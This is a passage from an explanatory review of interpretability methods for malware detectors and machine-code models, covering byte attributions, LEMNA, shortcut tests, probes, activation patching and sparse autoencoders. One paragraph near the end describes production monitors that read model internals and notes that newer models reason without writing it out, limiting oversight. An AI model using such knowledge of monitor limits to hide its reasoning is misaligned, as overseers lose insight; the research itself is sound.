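Byte values that the later layers treat as interchangeable should have similar embedding vectors, so Coull and Gardner looked for outliers, values that belonged to no cluster. In the small and baseline versions, nearly all values fell into one big cluster. The outliers that these versions shared included 00 to 03, the letters e, o and t, and e8, which begins a `call` instruction. Coull and Gardner interpreted 00 to 03 as register numbers. They may be, but small numbers also occur as lengths, counts and padding,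 and the embedding has only one vector per value for all of these uses. As with instruction embeddings, frequency could also explain some of the outliers, since common values receive more updates during training.

The first layer has 96 filters, each covering eleven bytes. Coull and Gardner recorded the 100 strongest responses and their offsets for 4,000 files, half of them malware. They then used a PE parser and a disassembler to identify what was at those offsets in six files from the ransomware families WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit. Most of the prominent filters responded to text or to common instruction sequences. One filter in the baseline version responded to the letters r and s in names such as `GetProcAddress`, an imported Windows function. Another responded to several pushes followed by a call, which is how 32-bit code passes several arguments. The filters in the dropout version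 were more specific. One responded only to the word "Directory", and the most active one responded only to padding between sections.

For the network as a whole, they used GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at points between the file and randomly drawn background files. Bytes are discrete, so they computed the attributions on the embeddings and added up the ten values for each byte. They then joined neighbouring bytes whose scores had the same sign into segments and added up the scores in each segment. Adding them up favours long segments, since hundreds of tiny scores can outweigh four large ones.

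For the WannaCry worm, the network's evidence of malware included a tiny checksum field set to zero, the lack of a security directory, which signed programs have, and the import and export tables of a second program embedded in the file. Malware analysts have long used such features in hand-made detectors. A wrong checksum does no harm by itself, but a large fraction of malware has one. So a highlight in the header can mark a cue that analysts recognise, and its location alone doesn't make it a shortcut. The instruction sequences from the first layer were not among the important features of the whole network.

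Coull and Gardner were at first puzzled to find some of the strongest evidence for a benign file in the Rich header, a block of scrambled data that only Microsoft's linker adds. The network could hardly have learned anything from the scrambled contents, so they suggested that it detects the header's presence from the position of a string that follows it. Since a fair amount of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi, a file with a Rich header is more likely to be benign. This is a good hypothesis, but they did not test it.

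They were most surprised that more data and dropout gave features that applied more evenly to malware and benign files, yet detection got worse. They proposed that features specific to malware work like the signatures in older antivirus programs, where presence or absence is enough to classify a file. They also considered whether the dropout version needed longer training, but its validation loss had stopped improving.

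The comparison between the small and baseline versions is weak evidence because their training files differ in number, dates, sampling and malware share. The small version's training set was also 50% malware, like the test set. Only the dropout comparison changes a single factor. "General" here means only that the strongest responses were about as common in malware (55%) as in benign files (45%), and there is no obvious reason why such features should work better on new files. The network whose features looked most general performed worst of the three, so that would have been a poor way to choose between them.

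### Headers or code?

Coull and Gardner contrasted their findings with MalConv's reliance on headers and credited the deeper architecture and large training set. But the two studies also used different attribution methods and different files. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, compared the two architectures more directly. Both networks had trained on the same public dataset, EMBER. The researchers applied integrated gradients with an empty-file baseline to 210 malware and 210 benign files, squared the attributions and calculated each region's share:

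| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack | Code | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 5% | 26% | 54% | 16% |
| MalConv | Malware | 7% | 9% | 51% | 33% |
| Coull and Gardner's design | Benign | 2% | 41% | 48% | 9% |
| Coull and Gardner's design | Malware | 3% | 11% | 55% | 31% |

By this measure, about half of the attribution falls on code in both networks, so depth makes little difference. The MalConv result also conflicts with the earlier one, because the COFF and optional headers belong to "everything else" and so receive at most 33% of the attribution in malware, well below the share for code. The two teams used the same attribution method but added up the scores differently. When signed scores are added, strong evidence for and against malware inside a long code section can cancel. Squaring the scores first prevents this but gives a few extreme bytes a lot of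 influence. A report on byte attributions should probably include both totals.

The regions also differ greatly in size, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge. The DOS header has 64 bytes, about 0.006% of a one-megabyte input, so a 5% share is roughly 800 times what an even spread would give it. That ratio supports the original worry about the DOS header better than the raw percentage does. The slack figures are harder to interpret because all the benign files came from one Windows 11 folder, and files with a common origin may have similar gaps. The researchers also measured the overlay, which is data appended after the last section, and got exactly zero. But most of the files were longer than a megabyte, so neither network received their overlays.

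### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed a method for security applications that needs only a network's inputs and outputs. They criticised both EKLAVYA's saliency maps and LIME for ignoring dependencies between inputs. LIME hides random sets of features and fits a linear formula to the outputs.

Suppose a detector outputs 1, for a function start, when both bytes of `89 e5` follow a `55`, and 0 when either of those two bytes is hidden. If we hide each of the two half the time, the best-fitting linear formula gives each a weight of 1/2 and subtracts 1/4. It predicts 0.75 when both bytes are present, 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is, so it is wrong by 0.25 every time. Bytes in machine code constantly depend on each other this way, because several of them make up one instruction.

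LEMNA replaces the single formula with a mixture of K linear ones:

y = Σ_k π_k (β_k · x + ε_k)

Here x is the altered input, β_k holds the weights of formula k, ε_k is its error term and π_k is its share in the mixture. Fitting alternates between assigning the altered inputs to formulas and refitting each formula to the inputs assigned to it. In the example, if each formula may include a constant, x_1 + x_2 − 1 is correct unless both bytes are hidden, and a second formula that always gives 0 covers that case. The explanation consists of the largest weights in the formula that fits best around the real input.

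The second ingredient, called fused lasso, limits how much the weights of neighbouring features may differ:

Σ_j |β_k,j − β_k,j−1| ≤ S

This encourages the method to select whole groups of adjacent bytes, whether or not the network treats those bytes as a group. For the byte-level detector, Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001. If that value is taken literally, no two of a formula's 200 weights can differ by more than 0.0001, so the ranking depends on tiny differences.

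LEMNA was tested on two classifiers. One is a recurrent network that marks function starts in sequences of up to 200 bytes with 99.99% accuracy. The other detects malicious PDF files with 98.64% accuracy. It reads 135 hand-made properties instead of bytes, so S was set to 10,000, which in effect turns the grouping off. LEMNA's formulas matched the function-start detector's outputs with a typical error of 0.010 to 0.020, compared with 0.153 to 0.178 for LIME. For the PDF classifier, the errors were 0.026 for LEMNA and 0.118 for LIME.

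A close fit doesn't guarantee that the selected features matter, so they ran three further tests. These are the results for the top 25 bytes in unoptimised code:

- When they blanked the selected bytes, the original label survived in only 5.79% of cases.
- When they copied the selected bytes into a sequence with the opposite label, that sequence took on the original label in 93.94% of cases.
- When they kept the selected bytes and filled the rest at random, the original label remained in 98.04% of cases.

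LEMNA beat both LIME and random selection in all three tests. On the PDF classifier, LIME did no better than random selection.

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, got a different ranking when they rebuilt the PDF classifier and LEMNA. In their deletion test, where a smaller area is better, LEMNA scored 0.405, LIME 0.257 and integrated gradients 0.206. LIME also beat LEMNA on their three other systems, one of which reads sequences of source code. Repeated runs of LEMNA on the same PDF file shared only about 30% of their top ten features. Warnecke and colleagues used three formulas, while Guo and colleagues used six, and they did not test the function-start detector, so the original result for bytes may still hold. But LEMNA's advantage on the PDF classifier looks fragile, and integrated gradients are the safer choice for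 anyone with access to the network.

### Finding the cause of a strange highlight

*Neurlux* (Jindal, Salls and colleagues, 2019) shows highlights that look plainly wrong. One of its networks reads, character by character, reports of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The network's saliency scores were often highest on file hashes, file names and library addresses. A file's hash changes completely if one byte of the file changes, so it is useless for recognising new malware. In one malware report that the network misjudged as benign, the highest scores fell on parts of the words "address" and "end".

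Such a highlight may come from a shortcut in the data, like `endbr64` in jTrans, or mark a real cue that the expert didn't know. The attribution method may also have put the score in the wrong place.

The natural way to check for a shortcut is to test the network on data from a new source. The character-level network's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 69.8% on programs from another collection, and to 62.7% on reports from another sandbox. The accuracy of Neurlux itself, which reads whole words, fell from 96.8% to about 87% in both cases. This fits the suspicion that the character-level network relied on details of one source, but the drops don't show which ones. A drop is more informative if the new source differs from the old one in one known respect.

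Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, held out all benign programs built with one set of tools, Microsoft's Visual C++. MalConv's AUC fell from 0.999993 on files from familiar tools to 0.958 on the held-out group, and the share of benign files it flagged rose from 0.09% to 29.9%. A version that reads whole files did no better, so the cause wasn't missing data at the ends of files. Coull and Gardner's network had apparently treated Microsoft's linker as a sign of a benign file, but MalConv, trained without benign examples of this kind, gave 18% of the held-out files a malware score above 0.999. A build tool evidently indicates different things in different collections. Canale found similar accidental patterns elsewhere. On Linux, 61% of the benign programs but only 0.85% of the malware used position-independent code, a compiler setting.

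*Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) introduced MalwareFormer, a byte-level Transformer that reaches 98.35% accuracy, but it would need the same kind of test before anyone could say what it relies on.

Researchers can also vary the mix of training data. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) studied packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs. All their malware was packed. They trained classifiers on six mixtures in which the packed share of the benign files rose from none to all, then inspected by hand the bytes behind the most important features. Between 85% and 90% of these features were traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text. When packing became less useful for identifying malware, the classifiers relied on other artefacts instead. These classifiers used hand-made features, so giving a network meaningful inputs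 does not prevent it from learning shortcuts.

Hand-made features still seem to stay useful for longer than learned ones. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and tested them on files collected five years later. Detectors with hand-made features still performed well, whereas most deep networks excelled only right after deployment. Canale's model with structural features also kept an AUC of 0.9996 on the held-out tools. A feature can therefore predict malware for years even if it has nothing to do with malicious behaviour, so it is hard to dismiss a highlight just because an expert calls it an artefact.

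One can check whether a strange highlight is a real cue by counting how often the pattern occurs with each label in new files. For example, LEMNA highlighted the bytes `ed 5e` after a `31` that began a function. Together, the three bytes open `_start`, a helper function that the linker adds to programs, while `31` alone often occurs in the middle of functions. Guo and colleagues counted this as new knowledge the detector had learned. The pattern is a real cue for programs from that toolchain, but it could easily fail on others.

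The count doesn't show that the network uses the pattern. Showing that requires a matched pair of files that differ only in the suspected cue. For the Rich header, a researcher could build a harmless program and make two copies, one with the header blanked in place and one with it removed, so that the following string moves. If Coull and Gardner are right that the network detects the string's position, removing the header should change the score much more than blanking it.

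If a result is an artefact of the explanation method, it should disappear when the method changes but the network and file don't. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) keeps strong detectors fixed, so any change in the attributions must come from settings such as the choice of background files. One of its concerns is again that the features aren't independent, because headers, sections, imports and byte statistics all depend on the same file structure.

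On the source-code system that Warnecke and colleagues tested, each explanation method chose a different set of ten top features. Jindal and colleagues used saliency for the character-level network but attention weights for Neurlux, so some of the contrast between the odd highlights and the sensible ones may come from the methods. Running integrated gradients with two baselines on both networks, and on an untrained copy of each, would show how much of the contrast comes from the methods.

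## Confirming a feature with probes and interventions

Blanking a file's Rich header, or moving the string after it, can show whether a detector's output depends on that cue, but shows much less about what the network represents internally. A network that predicts "three arguments" when a function reads rdx may track which registers still hold the caller's values, or it may only have memorised that `add %rdx,%rax` usually means three arguments. Probes test whether a property is present in the internal vectors, and interventions test whether the network uses it.

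### Training a probe

For EKLAVYA, we might ask whether the running summary records that the latest instruction read an argument. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a script that labels each instruction 1 if it reads an argument register that the function hasn't yet written to, and 0 otherwise.
2. Freeze the network's weights, run the functions through it and save the summary vector h after every instruction.
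3. Split the functions into training and test sets by source package.
4. Train a small classifier on the saved vectors. A linear probe computes p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))), and training adjusts only w and b.
5. Measure accuracy on the test set, then repeat everything on an untrained copy of the network and on the instruction embeddings alone.

For example, if w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and h = (1, 0.5), then w · h + b = 1 and p ≈ 0.73, so the probe's output is yes.

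Freezing the weights prevents the network from learning the property during the test. *INSPECT* (2023), which probes Transformers trained on source code, also freezes them. The embeddings are a useful comparison because the embedding of `imul %rcx,%rax` is the same whether or not the function has already overwritten rcx. No probe on that embedding can distinguish the two cases, so if a probe on the summaries can, the recurrent layers have added the information.

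### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself. If the vectors reveal which instruction is present, a large probe can memorise a label for each one, and its accuracy then reflects its own memory. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity with a second task that only memorisation can solve. For each distinct word they drew one label at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the sentence. They defined

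selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For machine code, the control task would give each distinct instruction a random label of 0 or 1. Suppose the test set has 200 instructions, half of which read an argument (the numbers are invented). A linear probe labels 180 correctly on the real task and 130 on the control task, so its selectivity is 90% − 65% = 25 points. A larger probe labels 184 and 178 correctly, so its selectivity is 92% − 89% = 3 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have achieved this by memorising. Accuracy on the control task also has a ceiling, because a probe can't memorise labels for instructions that aren't in its training data. If 95% of the test instructions are in the training data, the best expected score is 95% plus half of the remaining 5%, or 97.5%.

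Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model with recurrent layers. The real task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

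Dropout, then the usual remedy for overly powerful probes, didn't help here, while shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy.

Selectivity can also change the conclusion drawn from an untrained control. A linear probe scored 96.6 on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 on an untrained recurrent layer, which suggests that training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe on the untrained layer relied on recognising words, and that the probe on the trained layer, where words were harder to recognise, must have used something else to reach similar accuracy. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since nearly all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task.

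*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation. The same problem arises in code, where `imul %rcx,%rax` reads an argument in one function and a temporary value in another. This makes the real task harder than the control, so selectivity can be low, or even negative, for a network that represents the property well.

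*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a language model by prompting it. This method scored 74.48% on a control task, which uses random labels. By selectivity it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A correct label takes 0.15 bits to transmit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and one bit if the probability was 0.5. The total also includes the effort of learning the task, so a probe that has to memorise gets a worse score even if it ends up accurate.

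Researchers can also design a control for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. The same kind of control would suit machine code, where position could also be a shortcut because argument reads cluster near the start of a function.

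### Readable but unused

Suppose a summary has just two entries. The first counts the argument registers read so far, and the second is 1 if the code is unoptimised. The score for "three arguments" is

2 × h_1 + 0 × h_2

A probe with w = (0, 1) recovers the optimisation level perfectly and with high selectivity, but changing h_2 never affects the score. Real networks are likely to contain such unused information. Unoptimised functions begin in a stereotyped way, which affects the summary from the first few instructions, and training puts little pressure on a network to remove information that does no harm.

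A probe can also succeed by detecting a property that correlates with the intended one. If functions with three arguments tend to be longer, a probe for length may detect the argument count, which the network does use. Intervening along that probe's direction would change the output, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network relies on length.

### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention changes one feature of the input and as little else as possible. Adding and removing `endbr64`, which exposed the shortcut in jTrans, is an example. This method needs no access to the network's internals, but it can't locate the feature inside the network.

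The second removes a direction from the internal vectors. If u is a vector of length 1 along the probe's w, and m is the average summary, the edited summary is

h′ = h − ((h − m) · u) u

With h = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and an average first entry of 2, the result is (2, 4). Every summary now has the same value along u, so this probe can no longer distinguish them. Using the average instead of zero keeps the vectors closer to ones the network normally produces. If this edit worsens the predictions more than removing random directions does, the network was using something along u. The next step is to train a new probe on the edited vectors, because the property may still be readable along another direction.

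The third, activation patching, swaps activations, the internal values computed for one input, between two runs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure for image models. The researcher saves an activation from a base run, substitutes it for the corresponding one in a target run, and checks whether the score for, say, "vacuum cleaner" rises enough to change the prediction. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) applies the method to language models reading source code in which cues to the program's meaning compete. The paper repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's caution that a successful patch is evidence of a causal contribution in one particular setup and does not explain the model's whole algorithm.

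Little work of this kind has been published on machine code. The probes on NumAnchor's embeddings and the edits to `endbr64` come closest, but nobody seems to have published activation swaps on EKLAVYA or its successors.

### An experiment on argument counting

The six-instruction function that computes (a × b + c) × 10 makes a good starting point, because changing a single operand removes an argument. Call the original version A:

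```
1   mov   %rdi,%rax
2   imul  %rsi,%rax
3   add   %rdx,%rax
4   mov   $10,%rcx
5   imul  %rcx,%rax
6   ret
```

The researcher writes down the expected count for each edited version before running the network:

| Version | Change | Expected count |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3 |
| B | Line 3 becomes `add %rsi,%rax` | 2 |
| C | Line 3 becomes `sub %rdx,%rax` | 3 |
| D | Lines 4 and 5 trade places | 4 |

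B is the main test. It has the same length and opcodes as A, and it is a valid function that computes (a × b + b) × 10. C checks that the network doesn't react to just any change in line 3. D contains the same instructions as A, reordered so that the function reads rcx before overwriting it. A network that ignores instruction order will still answer "three". D is a bit unnatural because its write to rcx has no effect and an optimising compiler would delete it, so a failure on D alone is weak evidence.

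One function is weak evidence, so a script should make the same edits to a few hundred test functions in which only one instruction reads the last argument register. EKLAVYA treats whole instructions as words, so both versions of the edited line must be common in the training code. The test might count as passed if the answer drops by one in at least 80% of the A–B pairs and changes in at most 5% of the A–C pairs.

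To make the matching swap inside the network, the researcher first computes the margin, which is the score for "three" minus the score for "two". Suppose it is 2.0 for A and −1.0 for B. The researcher runs A and saves its summaries after line 3, then runs B and inserts one of the saved summaries at the same point. The researcher predicts that B's answer will change from "two" to "three".

There is a trap here. The two versions differ only in line 3, and everything that the network learns about line 3 passes through the first layer's summary. If the swap replaces that whole summary, all later calculations receive the same numbers as in A, and the answer is bound to be A's. This is a good test of the software but says nothing about features. A smaller swap is informative. The researcher can train a linear probe for "the function has read rdx as an argument", take its unit direction u, and move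 B's summary only along that direction:

h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · u) u

If the margin rises from −1.0 to 1.4, the swap has restored (1.4 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 80% of the difference between A and B. Shifts of the same size in random directions should restore much less. The same swap between A and C should leave the answer at "three".

An even stronger test would be to add the shift from this pair to the summaries of unrelated two-argument functions. If their predicted counts also rise to three, the direction represents something more general than a detail of this one function.

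### Backup routes

Removing a feature can have no effect even when the network uses it. The earlier example was a network that copies its input into two places and outputs 1 if either holds a 1. Switching off one place had no effect, but forcing a 1 into either place changed the output. If a network outputs 1 only when both places hold a 1, removing one of them changes the output, but inserting a single 1 does not. Researchers who try both removal and insertion will therefore miss fewer of the features a network uses.

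EKLAVYA has obvious places for such backups. Each of its three layers keeps its own summary, so after line 3 the third layer may already hold what the researcher removes from the second. The removal should therefore cover all the layers and all later positions. In unoptimised code, an edit to the input should also cover the instructions that read the stack copies. If removing the feature from the second layer has no effect, the researcher can report that result but can't conclude from it that the network doesn't use the feature.

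### Eighteen numbers and the Kronecker coefficients

A study from pure mathematics shows how researchers can follow up a saliency result without images or a reader who knows assembly. A partition of n is a way of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, listed from largest to smallest. For n = 6, the partition 4 + 1 + 1 becomes (4, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), with zeros filling the list to length n. Every three partitions of n have a Kronecker coefficient, a whole number that counts how often one basic type of symmetry appears when two others are combined. Mathematicians have looked for a simple counting rule for these coefficients since 1938. Even deciding whether a coefficient is zero is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

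In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025) trained a network to predict whether a Kronecker coefficient is zero from the 3n numbers in its three partitions. The network had two hidden layers of 16 units. They computed gradients for n from 6 to 14 and found that the middle entries of each partition had the lowest saliency. They then trained a new classifier on only the first three and last three entries of each partition, 18 numbers in total. Accuracy hardly changed, which they took as confirmation that these entries are the most important.

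The retraining does show that, for a classifier of this kind, the 18 entries carry about as much usable information as the full input. For n = 6 they are the full input, but for n = 14 they leave out 24 of 42 numbers. One reason the omitted numbers add little is that a partition's entries are in order and add up to n. If n is 12, the first three entries are 5, 3 and 2, and the last three are zeros, then the middle can only contain a single 2 or two 1s.

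Like other remove-and-retrain tests, this one doesn't establish what the first network used. The paper provides a counterexample with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection where an ordinary network learns a single weight. These networks mostly relied on the first half of each partition. Classifiers given either the first half or the outer entries reached accuracies in the mid-80s, and a single number per triple, based on how far each partition is from all the others, gave about 83%. Because so many inputs give similar accuracy, the retraining result can't identify which one the first network relied on.

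The last three entries are especially doubtful. For n = 12, only four of the 77 partitions have at least ten parts, so the last three entries are zero in the other 73. In about 85% of all triples, they are zero in all three partitions. A gradient can be large for an input that almost never varies. Retraining on the first three entries alone would have shown whether the last three contribute anything.

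To learn about the first network, one would leave it unchanged and vary its input. One run could use (5, 3, 2, 2, 0, …) and the other (5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, …), with the other two partitions in the triple fixed. Both are partitions of 12 with the same outer entries. If the output often changes as much as it does when the outer entries change, the network uses the middle entries after all.

The network's accuracy also matters. The network behind the saliency map was right roughly 80% of the time, while a Transformer in the same paper reached 99.42% for n = 12 and 99.65% for n = 13. The Transformer relies on more than the small network found, and Butbaia and colleagues leave the question of how it works for future research.

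### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only properties that someone has thought of. Sparse autoencoders look for features without a list. They approximate each internal vector x as

x ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

where the directions d_j are learned, there are many more of them than x has entries, and nearly all the strengths z_j are zero for any one input.

Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that autoencoder directions often got similar description scores in random and trained Transformers, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. To check that the score could drop, they gave each occurrence of a word fragment a fresh random vector, so that the fragment no longer had a consistent identity. The score fell to about chance. Consistent input vectors therefore seem to be enough to produce directions that a language model can describe. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing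 extra in trained networks, and they cite a chess study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

In machine code, a direction that responds only to `push %edi` would be easy to describe even in a random network, because each distinct instruction has its own vector. A direction that responds when an instruction reads a register the function hasn't yet written to would be stronger evidence of a learned feature, because it depends on the earlier instructions.

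In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true directions were known. Each data point was a 100-dimensional vector that combined about 20 of 3,200 directions. When all directions were equally common, three of the designs reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the true directions; one of the three found only 3. The fourth design found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, the best design recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the directions they recovered were common ones.

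Their partly random autoencoders also did well on real language models in tests that go beyond description. On a test that edits a model's knowledge by changing individual directions, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A successful intervention therefore doesn't by itself show that training found a special direction. Like a probe, it needs a random comparison.

A recognisable feature may also matter little to the output. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, grouped features by how well a language model could describe them, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and removed one group at a time. Almost all the groups had nearly the same effect on the studied model's predictions, except for two with very high description scores.

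Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) returned to individual neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so most of the computation depends on a few strong activations. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though this was a rather easy test because the alternative was random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This tests recognisability and use together, because the description has to be good enough for the model to run on the simulated activations.

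The large laboratories have also moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a similar account of Anthropic's team in December 2026. Describing a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Part of the motive is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less.

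The Jacobian lens, one of these tools, uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents at each intermediate layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readouts. It now identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Like a probe, the lens can show that a concept is probably present, but testing whether the model uses that concept still requires changing it and observing the output.

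### Repeating the test on other training runs

A feature found in one trained network may be an accident of its random starting weights. In *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*, Saletta and Ferretti (2021) looked for recurring neurons by training 30 copies of a network that compresses and reconstructs vectors of Java methods, each copy on a different random sample. They scored each neuron by its highest absolute correlation with any neuron in another copy, measured on the same test set of methods.

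Most neurons scored either 0 or above 0.8, but many of the high scores came from neurons that were almost never active. Two neurons that are inactive on nearly every input will match without representing anything. The remaining neurons scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and Saletta and Ferretti judged the technique unsuitable for their networks. Taking the best match among many also inflates the score, and neurons that only respond to a method's length will correlate across copies. Anyone repeating the technique should drop inactive neurons first and run the same calculation on untrained copies for comparison.

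Even with these repairs, matching neurons is too strict a test, because two copies can represent the same property along different directions, spread over different neurons, just as separately trained embeddings place the same instruction at unrelated points. Repeating the whole test on each copy is safer. For argument counting, that means training a new probe for each copy, making the same edits to the same functions, and repeating the swap with that copy's own direction.

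Each copy's result should be reported separately. Suppose five copies have equal accuracy and their answers drop from three to two in 84%, 81%, 86%, 52% and 83% of the A–B pairs. The average of 77% is just below the pass mark of 80%, but four copies passed and one fell far short. The copy at 52% probably counts arguments partly by some other cue, which a saliency map for that copy might help to find.
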